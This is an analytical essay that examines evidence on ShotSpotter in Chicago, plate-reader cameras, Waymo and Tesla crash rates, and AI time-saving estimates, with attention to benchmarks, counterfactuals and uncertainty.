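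Topper and Ferrazares describe the data in a 2024 draft with almost identical results. They obtained Chicago police records for 2016 to 2022 through freedom of information requests and focused on Priority 1 calls, which concern threats to life and other urgent events. The delays were about one minute for dispatch and two minutes for arrival. Once every planned district had sensors, police responded to about 70 alerts a day, which took about 75 hours of officers' time to investigate.

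If the alerts caused the delays, the delays should be longest when officers are scarce. Topper and Ferrazares found the longest delays on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with many alerts. This makes it less likely that another change in the same districts caused the delays, though the new support centres opened at about the same time. The dispatch result is more reliable than the arrival result, because arrival times were missing for about 45% of calls.

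Topper and Ferrazares correctly note that difference-in-differences requires common trends, not a random order. But the districts with the most gun violence got sensors first, as they also note, and this makes common trends harder to assume. The assumption is less plausible for shootings than for the time a dispatcher needs to find a free officer, because the city chose the order in response to a surge in gun violence in 2016. Regression to the mean after that surge could make the sensors look more effective than they were.

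### Chicago switches the sensors off

Mayor Brandon Johnson ended the contract in September 2024, which allowed the same kind of comparison as a rollout. If the sensors had been preventing violence, violence should have risen in the areas that lost them relative to the areas that never had them.

Robert Vargas, a sociologist who directs the UChicago Justice Project, compared violent crime in the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2024. It fell by 17.8% in the police beats (small patrol areas) that had lost sensors, according to WTTW News' *CPD Data Shows Steep Drop in Shootings, Homicides* (2025), and police figures showed a 17.7% fall citywide. Vargas told the station that city leaders deserved credit for "pulling the plug on ineffective technology". Johnson cited the analysis as proof that removing the sensors "did not prevent us from lowering crime in those areas".

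Johnson's statement is literally true, but crime fell by the same percentage across the whole city, so the figures are not evidence that removing the sensors helped. PBS made this point in a broadcast about the analysis, and SoundThinking's *Chicago’s Recent Crime Trends* added that violent crime was falling nationally. The figures are evidence against the prediction that violence would surge without the sensors, but they are a weak test for smaller effects because violent crime includes robberies and beatings in which nobody fires a gun.

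Homicides fell by 37.5% in the former sensor beats and by 30% citywide. The gap between those beats and the rest of the city may have been much larger, because the citywide figure includes them. The areas with sensors had about 80% of Chicago's fatal shootings in 2017–19. If they also had 80% of its homicides in early 2024, their fall accounts for the entire citywide fall (0.8 × 37.5 = 30), and homicides in the rest of the city didn't fall at all. A difference-in-differences estimate would then imply that switching off the sensors cut homicides by more than a third. That is hard to believe, and there are other possible explanations. The city had expanded its violence-prevention programmes and was concentrating police on its most violent areas, most of which had probably had sensors. There are also so few homicides elsewhere in the city that chance could have hidden a fall.

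The later figures show a smaller fall. *Chicago After Shotspotter*, an interactive map by the UChicago Justice Project, shows that violent crime in former sensor beats fell 11.3% in the first nine months of 2025. If both analyses defined violent crime the same way, it hardly fell in those beats between July and September.

The news site CWB Chicago, which supported the sensors, kept a list of people found shot in the former sensor areas when nobody had called to report gunfire or callers had given a poor location. By August 2025 the list included 54 people. The site's managing partner, Tim Hecke, told WTTW News that the list was meant to show the system's potential to save lives and speed up the response, not to reduce crime. That distinction is fair, but the list has no counterfactual. It doesn't show how many of the 54 an alert would have helped, or how many shooting victims police found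 too late while the sensors were on.

### Two minutes or one

In May 2026, the project published new figures on police response times to Priority 1 calls that were not about gunshots. In beats that used to have sensors, responses were on average 4.2 minutes faster in the six months after the shutdown than in the six months before. Johnson wrote that "the data proves we're doing what works", as quoted in City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026).

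SoundThinking correctly objected that the analysis compared summer with winter, and that response times had also improved by 2.04 minutes in the beats that never had sensors, so the relative improvement was about 2.2 minutes, not 4.2. The company added that a comparison with the same months a year earlier would have shown almost no effect. But the project's map includes such a comparison, for the first nine months of 2024 and 2025. Response times improved by 2.36 minutes in the former sensor beats and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere, a difference of 1.26 minutes.

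SoundThinking's third objection was that the two groups of beats are too different to compare, since the sensors were in the parts of the city with the most gunfire. If response times there had been about twice as long before the shutdown, the same percentage improvement everywhere would explain the whole 1.26 minutes. But by the company's own figures, average times in the sensor beats were never more than 1.8 minutes longer than in the others before the shutdown, which is far less than double. The groups could still have had different trends for other reasons.

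The timing is a more serious problem. According to SoundThinking's monthly calculations from the project's data, officers took 1.8 minutes longer to respond in sensor beats than elsewhere in May and June 2024. By July, the gap had closed, although the sensors stayed on until late September. The former sensor beats were only 0.7 minutes faster than elsewhere in October and 0.5 in November, then about 2.4 minutes faster from December to February. The alerts stopped all at once, so most of the benefit should have appeared in October. SoundThinking attributes the pattern to the seasons, but its twelve months of data can't show that the pattern repeats every year. The year-on-year comparison removes a regular seasonal pattern, but not the effect of whatever closed the gap in July 2024.

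The company also criticised Vargas for leaving out calls about gunshots, which the sensors were supposed to help police reach faster. Leaving them out is reasonable for finding out whether police responded faster to other emergencies, and Topper and Ferrazares looked at the same kind of calls. But the result then doesn't cover any change in how fast police responded to gunfire. In police data cited by SoundThinking, officers reached gun violence about 2.4 minutes sooner after an alert alone than after an emergency call alone. This comparison is also imperfect, because the shootings that people report may differ from those they don't.

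Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) describes Vargas's response, a letter to a city council committee. He conceded that his analysis was not meant to "establish definitive causation". He defended using a broad set of calls, arguing that the company had sold the technology to the city as a way to reduce crime, and called the criticisms "not serious". He promised a causal analysis, with data and code, in August 2026. Searches up to early December did not find it.

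The best estimate from the withdrawal is therefore that response times to other urgent calls fell by a little over a minute more where the sensors had been than elsewhere. This is weak evidence on its own, because the project published no confidence interval and the monthly pattern fits an effect of the shutdown poorly. It is more believable alongside the rollout study, which found delays of one to two minutes when the sensors arrived. An unrelated local trend that slowed responses in 2017 and 2018 would have had to reverse in 2024 to produce both results.

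### Could the sensors have saved lives?

The sensors could be worthwhile without preventing any shootings if they help police reach wounded people in time. Chicago officers give first aid, such as applying tourniquets, before paramedics arrive. *Policy Evaluation Beyond Significance Testing*, a November 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, studied more than 41,000 people shot in Chicago between 2010 and September 2024. It compared victims on either side of the borders between districts with and without sensors.

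Hecke (2026) reported for CWB Chicago that victims on the side with sensors were less likely to die, a difference equivalent to about 49 fewer deaths a year. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers calculated that they would need about 87 years of data to settle the question by the usual standard. The University of Chicago Crime Lab had estimated about 85 fewer deaths a year in a similar analysis published in September 2024. SoundThinking was still citing the higher figure in 2026.

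The estimate of 49 is compatible with Connealy and colleagues' finding of no significant effect. Spread over 12 districts, 49 deaths a year is about 0.3 a month in each, well inside their interval if that interval is monthly. But the fatality rate could also fall without anyone being saved. If alerts lead police to people with minor wounds who would otherwise never have appeared in the records, the number of recorded victims rises and the share who die falls. In Camden, New Jersey, researchers found that the sensors got victims to hospital faster but did not change mortality, according to Vital City.

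The working paper argues that a city shouldn't wait for statistical significance. The contract cost about $9 million a year, and the federal government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so saving one life a year would cover the cost. The paper estimates a 70% to 99.6% probability that the benefits exceeded the costs. The higher figure assumes that the sensors caused no additional shootings. This is a sensible way to decide with limited evidence, but it doesn't show that the sensors saved 49 people a year. The calculation should also count delays to other emergency calls as a cost.

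Chicago may soon have another rollout to study. On 18 November 2026, the city council set a 30-day deadline for the city's head of procurement to choose a supplier for a new gunshot detection system or say why there was a delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

### Plate readers at 216 agencies

Chicago has only 12 districts with sensors to study. Mourtgos and Adams's study of fixed plate readers, discussed earlier, covered 216 police agencies that switched on their first cameras at different times. They reported an 11% fall in car theft in the first year after activation. Clearances of car theft (cases that police resolved, here by an arrest) rose by about 16%.

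Accounts of the study give the same 11% result but differ on the number of comparison agencies. In City Journal, Mourtgos and Adams, who wrote the study, give 1,800 "in the same population range", while Reason Foundation gives 3,108. Both could be right if the larger number includes agencies of all sizes, but neither account explains the difference. Mourtgos and Adams's figure is the better one to cite for the comparison they describe.

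The rise in clearances illustrates the check for earlier differences. It began before the recorded activation dates, when the agencies buying cameras were already diverging from the others, so the cameras can't be responsible for all of the 16% increase. The increase is also small in absolute terms. Nationally, police cleared only 8.2% of reported car thefts by arrest in 2023, so if the rise is in that rate, it amounts to about one more cleared case for every 100 thefts.

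The early rise is also a reason to doubt the 11%. If it came from a wider push against car theft, as Mourtgos and Adams suggest, that push could also have reduced thefts over the following year, by putting prolific thieves in jail or by frightening others. The authors found no similar fall in other property crime at the same agencies. A general improvement in policing or a change in crime reporting is therefore a less likely cause, but a campaign aimed specifically at car theft would produce the same pattern.

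The fall in car theft could also be regression to the mean. It was concentrated where car theft had been worst before the cameras arrived, according to *Independent Study* (2026), a post by Flock Safety, the vendor whose cameras the agencies installed. Flock concludes that the cameras help most where the problem is greatest, but some of those places may have bought cameras because of an unusually bad year. Comparing them with agencies that had a similar surge but bought cameras later would help to separate the two explanations.

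There is too little earlier evidence to settle the question. More than a decade ago, two randomised trials tested number-plate readers on patrol cars. Neither found a fall in car theft, though one found more arrests and recovered vehicles. Fixed cameras monitor a road all day, so their effect could well differ.

Flock supplied the study's treatment record, the month when each agency activated its first camera. The outcome record was the crime data that police agencies report to the FBI. Flock states that it did not fund the research or influence its design or results. By contrast, the company was directly involved in its own earlier paper, from 2024.

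This division protects against some obvious forms of manipulation. Flock could not change the theft counts, which the agencies had reported for other purposes. Neither the company nor a police chief could pick a favourable month as the baseline or leave out a crime category that had gone up. Other researchers can also obtain the same FBI data and check the calculation.

The study therefore depends on Flock for the activation dates and the list of agencies. It covers 216 agencies, while Flock's cameras are now in more than 6,000 communities. The gap may be harmless, since the activations were between 2017 and 2023 and many agencies did not report suitable data to the FBI. But an outsider would need the full customer list to confirm that nobody had left out agencies with poor results. Wrong dates could also distort the findings. If an agency's cameras went live three months before the recorded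 month, some of their effect would look like a trend that began before the cameras did. The date also doesn't show how much of a town the network covered, because the first camera may be one of five or one of fifty.

The comparison agencies may have had plate readers from another company, which would make the estimated effect too small. The outcome data are also not fully independent of the deployers, because each police agency counts its own car thefts and arrests before sending the figures to the FBI.

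Most importantly, neither set of records shows what else an agency was doing about car theft when it bought the cameras. Finding out would require local documents, such as overtime budgets, grant applications and records of when a department set up an auto-theft unit.

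## Crash rates of driverless cars, where there is no control group

Most of the studies so far compared places that had a system with places that didn't. This doesn't yet work for driverless cars, because they are such a small part of the traffic. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that in 2024 Waymo's driverless cars covered about 40 million miles in four urban areas, where people drove about 86 billion miles outside freeways. Even if every Waymo mile had replaced a human one and no Waymo had crashed, total crashes would have fallen by only about 0.05%.

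Researchers instead calculate how often driverless cars crash per mile and compare this with a benchmark rate, here the rate for human drivers in the same areas:

rate ratio = (driverless cars in crashes / driverless miles) / (human-driven vehicles in crashes / human miles)

The counterfactual is people driving the same distance at the average local crash rate. The driverless and human rates both have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a company's rate of crashed vehicles with the 1.9 figure would make an exactly average fleet look over 70% more dangerous than human drivers.

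### From 183 crashes to 82% fewer

Waymo's data page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. It counts crashes that injured anyone, inside or outside the Waymo, whoever was at fault. The rates and mileages for the five cities work out to 183 such crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. The human benchmark is 3.77 per million miles, which would be 1,023 crashes over the same distance. 183 is 82% fewer than 1,023, which matches the reported figure.

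If crashes happen independently, a count of 183 has a 95% confidence interval from about 157 to 212. Dividing both ends by 1,023 gives ratios of 0.15 and 0.21, a reduction of 79% to 85%. The human rate comes from billions of miles, so chance affects it very little. The table applies the same calculation to Waymo's three main outcomes.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
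|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These intervals cover only chance. The larger uncertainty is in the expected numbers, which depend on how Waymo built the benchmark.

### Which crashes count

Human crash figures come mostly from police reports, while companies running driverless cars have had to report much more minor collisions. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported (not counting those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

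Teoh and colleagues work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They read the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which can disable a driverless car after a very light impact. After exclusions, 372 reported crashes remained for Waymo's driverless cars, over 50 million miles. They judged that 25 of these were reportable to the police and another 39 might have been.

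| Waymo crashes counted | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
| Reportable or maybe reportable (64) | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| Clearly reportable (25) | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

The definition of a crash can therefore reverse the result. Counting all 372 is unfair to Waymo, because people don't call the police about a scratched bumper. Teoh and colleagues use the 64, which gives an interval of 60% to 75% fewer crashes.

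They also checked their judgements against signs in the company reports that police were involved. Across all companies, these signs appeared in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the maybes and 16% of those they had ruled out. They concluded that their method probably overstated how many crashes reached the police. But they had ruled out so many crashes that 16% of them is about 92. In total, about 180 crashes had some police involvement, compared with the 159 they counted. If the same proportion holds for Waymo, its reduction would fall only from 68% to 64%.

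### Crashes that nobody reported

Waymo avoids some of this judgement by counting crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, which are easier to identify in both sets of records. But people don't report every injury crash either. Nationally, an estimated 32% go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported human injury rate by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, the 1,023 expected crashes would be about 696, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%.

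Some correction for underreporting is reasonable, but 32% may be wrong for these cities, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting varies by place. The airbag comparison is a useful check because Waymo applies no correction to it, and it also shows an 82% reduction.

Teoh and colleagues made no correction and still found 81% fewer injury crashes. But the reports for seven of their 64 crashes didn't give the severity of any injuries. If every crash of unknown severity involved an injury, for both Waymo and human drivers, the reduction would be 75%.

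### Streets, hours and weather

Both analyses exclude freeways from the human benchmark, but they differ in how they match the streets driven by humans to those driven by Waymo's cars. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. Part of this gap arises because the two figures count different types of crashes. For injury crashes in the city, Teoh and colleagues found a 76% reduction. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), police reports in California omit many crashes that only damaged property, so the human rate for all crashes in the state is too low.

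The human crash rate also depends on the area it covers. Teoh and colleagues used a rate of 1.28 injury crashes per million miles, which covers the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in that difference. Most of the rest presumably comes from Waymo's choice of area, because it uses the county's crash records and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. If the benchmark were the wider area's rate, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's latest San Francisco rate would be about 65% lower than the human one, not 90%. Waymo's benchmark better matches a fleet that mostly drives on dense city streets, but it depends on the company's own record of where the cars went.

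The mileage for human drivers is also an estimate. In the federal figures that Teoh and colleagues used, driving in Phoenix fell by 18% from 2023 to 2024. The number of human-driven vehicles in crashes fell by less than 1%, so the calculated human crash rate rose from 4.56 to 5.55. They suspected a data error or a change in how the state reported mileage, but the drop in mileage made little difference to their overall result.

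Waymo's data page compares its cars with human drivers without matching the time of day. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a company study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses commercial traffic data to match it. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were roughly two to six times the average, depending on the outcome and the day. People driving in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's cars would have had 1.4 to 1.7 times the average crash rate. Compared with them, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles, with an interval from 77% to 88%.

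Night driving is presumably more dangerous partly because more drivers are drunk. The matched benchmark is right for estimating what would happen if Waymo replaced a typical driver at 2 a.m., but it is too easy a standard if Waymo replaced a sober taxi driver. Waymo says no public data on taxis and ride-hailing would support a comparison with such drivers across the outcomes it measures. Teoh and colleagues also note that beating the human average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, doesn't by itself make a car safe.

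The data can't support a claim about Waymo's safety in snow. None of its five cities gets much snow, so it is missing from both the Waymo data and the human data used for comparison.

### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger is empty. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much empty cars lower the share of driverless-car crashes that injure someone. In driverless-car crashes that caused a clear injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, someone was injured 28% of the time, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. When the driverless car had someone inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

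If having someone in every car raised Waymo's injury crashes in the same proportion, from 28 to 44, its reduction would be about 72% instead of 82%. Also dropping the correction for unreported crashes would lower it to about 59%. These estimates are rough because Jang's sample is small and includes another company's cars, and occupied cars may drive on different routes. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the suggestion that injury crashes fell only because its cars were empty when they crashed, but it doesn't show how many people would have been hurt if the cars had been occupied.

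Empty cars also add traffic. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel out its safety benefit, which understates its case. At an 82% lower crash rate, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced to cause as many crashes. The argument is weaker for passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus or walked. Their trips replace no human driving, so they can add crashes even if the car is very safe.

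### Why deaths are harder to judge

If a fleet has a true rate of r deaths per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). Setting this equal to 5% gives rn = 3.0, so

upper 95% limit on the rate = 3/n

This is called the rule of three. It gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a record of no events.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human-driven vehicles in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, the expected number of fatal crashes for Waymo would be 1.1, and the chance of having none would be about one in three. By the rule of three, the upper limit on Waymo's fatal crash rate is 0.06 per million miles, or 2.7 times the human rate, so the data can't rule out that its cars were more than twice as deadly as human drivers.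 Ruling out a rate as high as the human one would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

Waymo has now driven twice that distance, but it doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. At the rate above, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and only a count of zero or one would be significantly lower. Even if Waymo's cars halved the risk, they would have a count that low only about 20% of the time. Waymo could still publish the number of fatal crashes. Anyone can look for them in the federal reports, and a city official will want to know about them whether or not they are statistically significant.

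The evidence on injuries is much stronger than the evidence on deaths, because the benchmark predicts 1,023 injury crashes and only about six fatal ones. The evidence on serious injuries is in between. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death where the benchmark predicts 58, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. But a few missing records could change such a small count considerably. Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious cases would double the count, although the reduction would still be about 90%.

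As evidence about deaths, Waymo also cites its own simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it took the place of the other driver. Those results are encouraging, but they don't show how often the software would cause a fatal crash that a human would have avoided.

### What an outsider can check

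Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, so the crash counts don't depend only on what Waymo chooses to disclose. The rules, set out on NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, apply if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

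NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the crash reporting rules, effective 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Less serious crashes go into monthly reports if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that threshold, a company must still report some crashes, such as those involving only its own car. No human crash records have the same uneven threshold, so Waymo stopped using a human benchmark for its total crash count, which includes crashes with only property damage.

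Companies that fail to report under the order face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. In 2024 NHTSA announced a settlement with Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, over its failure to report fully on a crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

But NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and Teoh and colleagues had to leave its competitors out of their comparison because those companies published little or nothing. They selected the crashes and calculated the human crash rate independently, but relied on Waymo for the driverless mileage.

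An outsider can download Waymo's list of crashes, match it to the federal reports, and recalculate the result with a different benchmark. The company also publishes a log of corrections. In January 2025, it disclosed that an earlier download had wrongly marked eight injury crashes as having no injury. But an outsider can't check the mileage, how it is divided between neighbourhoods, or the videos that Waymo uses to see whether an airbag opened in a third vehicle. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their description of a crash confidential.

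A mileage error is unlikely to explain the main result. The 82% reduction would disappear only if Waymo's cars had driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million. A modest error would matter more in a comparison between two robotaxi companies with similar crash rates.

Jang avoided the need for mileage data by comparing how often driverless cars hit another car from behind with how often they are hit. Every two-car rear-end crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit, so the ratio for human drivers is 1. If cars are hit from behind roughly in proportion to how much they drive, the number of times they are hit can stand in for miles. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio for driverless cars was 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23, which is good evidence that they rarely run into the car in front. The ratio would exaggerate their advantage if they braked so abruptly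 that other drivers hit them more often. But Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven cars, although the interval just included no difference.

Waymo's own data fit this pattern. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the benchmark. Front-to-rear injury crashes, which a driverless car can do less to prevent when it is the one hit from behind, were only 48% below the benchmark and made up almost half of the 183.

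Jang's study also shows that the federal reports are limited because the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions, and it identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. Jang attributes the misses to the companies' wording, and used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result instead.

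Insurance claims are a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have better safety features, so Waymo's use of newer cars explains little of the difference.

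These are claims by other people against the car's insurer, so they partly reflect who was at fault. If someone rear-ends a Waymo waiting at a red light, there will usually be no such claim. The figures are therefore useful for judging how Waymo drives, but they don't measure the total number of people hurt in its crashes. People may also be more or less willing to claim against a large company with video of the crash. Unlike the IIHS reanalysis, the study is not an independent check, because Waymo took part in it.

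### Tesla and supervised driving

Tesla publishes safety figures for its driver-assistance software, which steers and controls the speed while a person supervises. The company reports miles driven per collision and compares them with an American average. Waymo warns against this unit on its data page because differences in it are hard to interpret. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate when the starting figure is 250,000, but cuts it by only a quarter when the starting figure is 750,000.

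Differences in road type can make a system look safer than human drivers when it isn't. Suppose people crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million on city streets, and drive equally on both, for an average of 2.5. If they use a system that is no safer than they are, and 90% of its miles are on freeways, its rate would be 1.3, so it would appear to cut crashes by almost half. A fair comparison needs separate rates for each type of road, which is why Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways.

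The definition of a crash can have a similar effect. Human drivers have 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark and 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the IIHS one. The two benchmarks cover different areas and years, but a company that compared its cars' airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes by human drivers could make its cars look about 60% safer even if they crashed just as often.

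The most important difference is that a person supervises the software and can brake in time to prevent a crash it might have caused, so the figures measure the driver and software together. Drivers may also turn the software off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, and those harder miles then count as ordinary human driving. If the driver takes over just before an impact, the figures also depend on how recently the software must have been on for the crash to count.

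Tesla can reasonably reply that people buy and use the driver and software together, so their combined crash rate is worth knowing. The federal reports don't allow a fair comparison of carmakers either. As NHTSA explains, a company whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes because it learns about more of them. Other carmakers may hear of a crash involving driver assistance only if the owner tells them. The reporting rules for driver assistance are also narrower than those for driverless cars. They leave out a crash in which a vehicle needed towing but nobody went to hospital, no airbag opened and no pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist was hit.

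None of this shows how safe the software would be without a supervisor. Tesla's driverless taxis could show this, but Electrek put their total at 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July 2026. At Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, where Tesla's service began, human drivers would have had about one injury crash over that distance. Even if Tesla's taxis had none, the upper limit from the rule of three would be 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate.

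## Time saved at work: company estimates and independent trials

To measure the working time an AI saves, a company needs to know the counterfactual, the time the same work would have taken without AI. Police records provide a benchmark for how often human drivers crash, but nobody keeps similar records of how long an accountant takes to write a memo. Companies have mostly estimated the counterfactual by asking the people who use the AI or by asking the AI itself.

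### From 100,000 conversations to 1.8% a year

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, asked the AI. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, took 100,000 conversations from the company's chat service. For each one, Claude estimated how long a professional would have needed without AI, and how long the task took with it. The saving is

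saving = 1 − (time with AI / time without AI)

The average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and the average saving was about 80%. Savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

To turn this into a figure for the whole economy, Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Claude also estimated how much of each occupation's time goes on each task. For example, it estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. The total gain is then

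gain = Σ (occupation's share of US wages) × (task's share of the occupation's time) × ln(time without AI / time with AI)

Tamkin and McCrory counted tasks that did not appear in the sample as zero. They assumed that it would take ten years for everyone to adopt AI for the tasks in the sample, and that the models would not improve in that time. Under these assumptions, US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, which would double the growth rate since 2019. Software developers account for 19% of the gain. They present the figure as an exercise, not a forecast, and expect models to improve.

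### What Claude could and couldn't see

Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's estimates of how long work takes without AI on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had estimated the time and then tracked it. The rank correlation between estimated and tracked times was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers. A rank correlation of 1 means the estimates put the tasks in the right order, and 0 means they are unrelated to the real order. Claude's result is respectable because it saw only the title and description of each task, while the developers knew the code.

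But a rank correlation measures only whether the tasks are in the right order, and the 80% depends on the number of minutes. Suppose a task takes 18 minutes with AI and would have taken 45 without it, a saving of 60%. If Claude estimates 90 minutes instead of 45, the estimated saving is 80%. If it doubles every estimate of the time without AI, the rank correlation doesn't change. In the test, Claude tended to overestimate, especially for short tasks, so the error probably made the saving look too large. The test also covered only software tasks, and it didn't check the estimates of the time with AI.

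Those estimates have a different problem because Claude has no data on what the user does after the conversation. If the user in the 90-minute example spends 18 minutes in the chat and another 30 checking and correcting the result, the saving falls from 80% to 47%. Anthropic acknowledges this omission and notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, as well as a loss of time.

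METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tried a similar method on seven of its technical staff (METR, 2026). It used 5,305 transcripts of their sessions with Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software. An AI judge estimated how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. To measure the time with AI, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. This count is better than a guess, but it leaves out long stretches of reading or testing with no typing.

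The staff appeared to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on these tasks. METR treats the figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. The judge estimated longer times than people did in most of the 34 cases used to check it. Staff also wouldn't have done some of the work without AI, so using AI for it saved no time. METR examined eight pieces of one staff member's work, and about half of the estimated time without AI was for things that person wouldn't have done without it.

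### A fast task in a slow week

Even an accurate estimate of an 80% time saving applies only to the tasks that people bring to the AI. Suppose those tasks fill four hours of a 40-hour week, or 10%. An 80% saving cuts them to 48 minutes, which saves the worker at most 3 hours and 12 minutes, or 8% of the week. Even if the AI did those tasks instantly, the worker would save no more than 10%.

If the worker fills the saved time with the same mix of work, output rises by 8.7% (1/0.92). Anthropic's formula gives about twice as much. An 80% saving means working five times as fast, and 0.10 × ln 5 is 0.16, which corresponds to about 17% more output. This is higher because the formula assumes people will do more of whatever has become faster, so the worker still spends four hours a week on the AI-assisted tasks and completes five times as many. That may be realistic for a programmer with a long list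 of useful features to build, but it is less so for a teacher, who doesn't need five times as many lesson plans.

The same ambiguity affects claims about individual workers. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours, at four times the usual speed, and then has four hours of meetings. The researcher does 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, or 2.5 times as much as without AI. But if the amount of coding stays at what took four hours without AI, the day shrinks from eight hours to five, and the gain is only 1.6 times.

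In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) tested how much these assumptions matter. It multiplied the saving on each task by the share of attempts in which Claude had succeeded. It also tried a version in which people can't easily replace slow tasks with fast ones, so the slow tasks hold back the total. In economic terms, this version has an elasticity of substitution below 1, while the original formula has an elasticity of 1. The table shows the extra productivity growth per year, in percentage points, based on the chat service and on businesses that connect Claude to their own software.

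| Assumption | Chat service | Business software |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Allowing for failures cuts the estimate by a third to a little under a half, and both changes together cut it by more than half. With an elasticity of 1.5, before allowing for failures, the estimate would rise to between 2.2 and 2.6. The correction for failures is uncertain because Claude judged its own success. It also treats a failed attempt as saving no time, but a person who spends 18 minutes on a failed attempt and then does the work by hand has lost that time.

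The newest edition of the index, from June 2026, doesn't update the 1.8% estimate. Instead, Anthropic (2026) reports a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 86% of whom said AI had made their work faster. The 1.8% still reflects the models and habits of late 2025. Current models are much more capable and often work for hours on their own, so the estimate could now be too low, even if the method overstated the savings at the time.

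### Asking people how much time they saved

A survey can account for the time workers spend checking and correcting an AI's output, which a chat transcript leaves out. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) used a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. Users of OpenAI's business service said they saved 40 to 60 minutes per active day, meaning a day on which they used the service. Someone who saves 50 minutes on two days out of five therefore saves an average of 20 minutes per working day.

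In late 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service ran a three-month trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a 7.4-hour day. The trial had no control group to show how long the same work took without Copilot.

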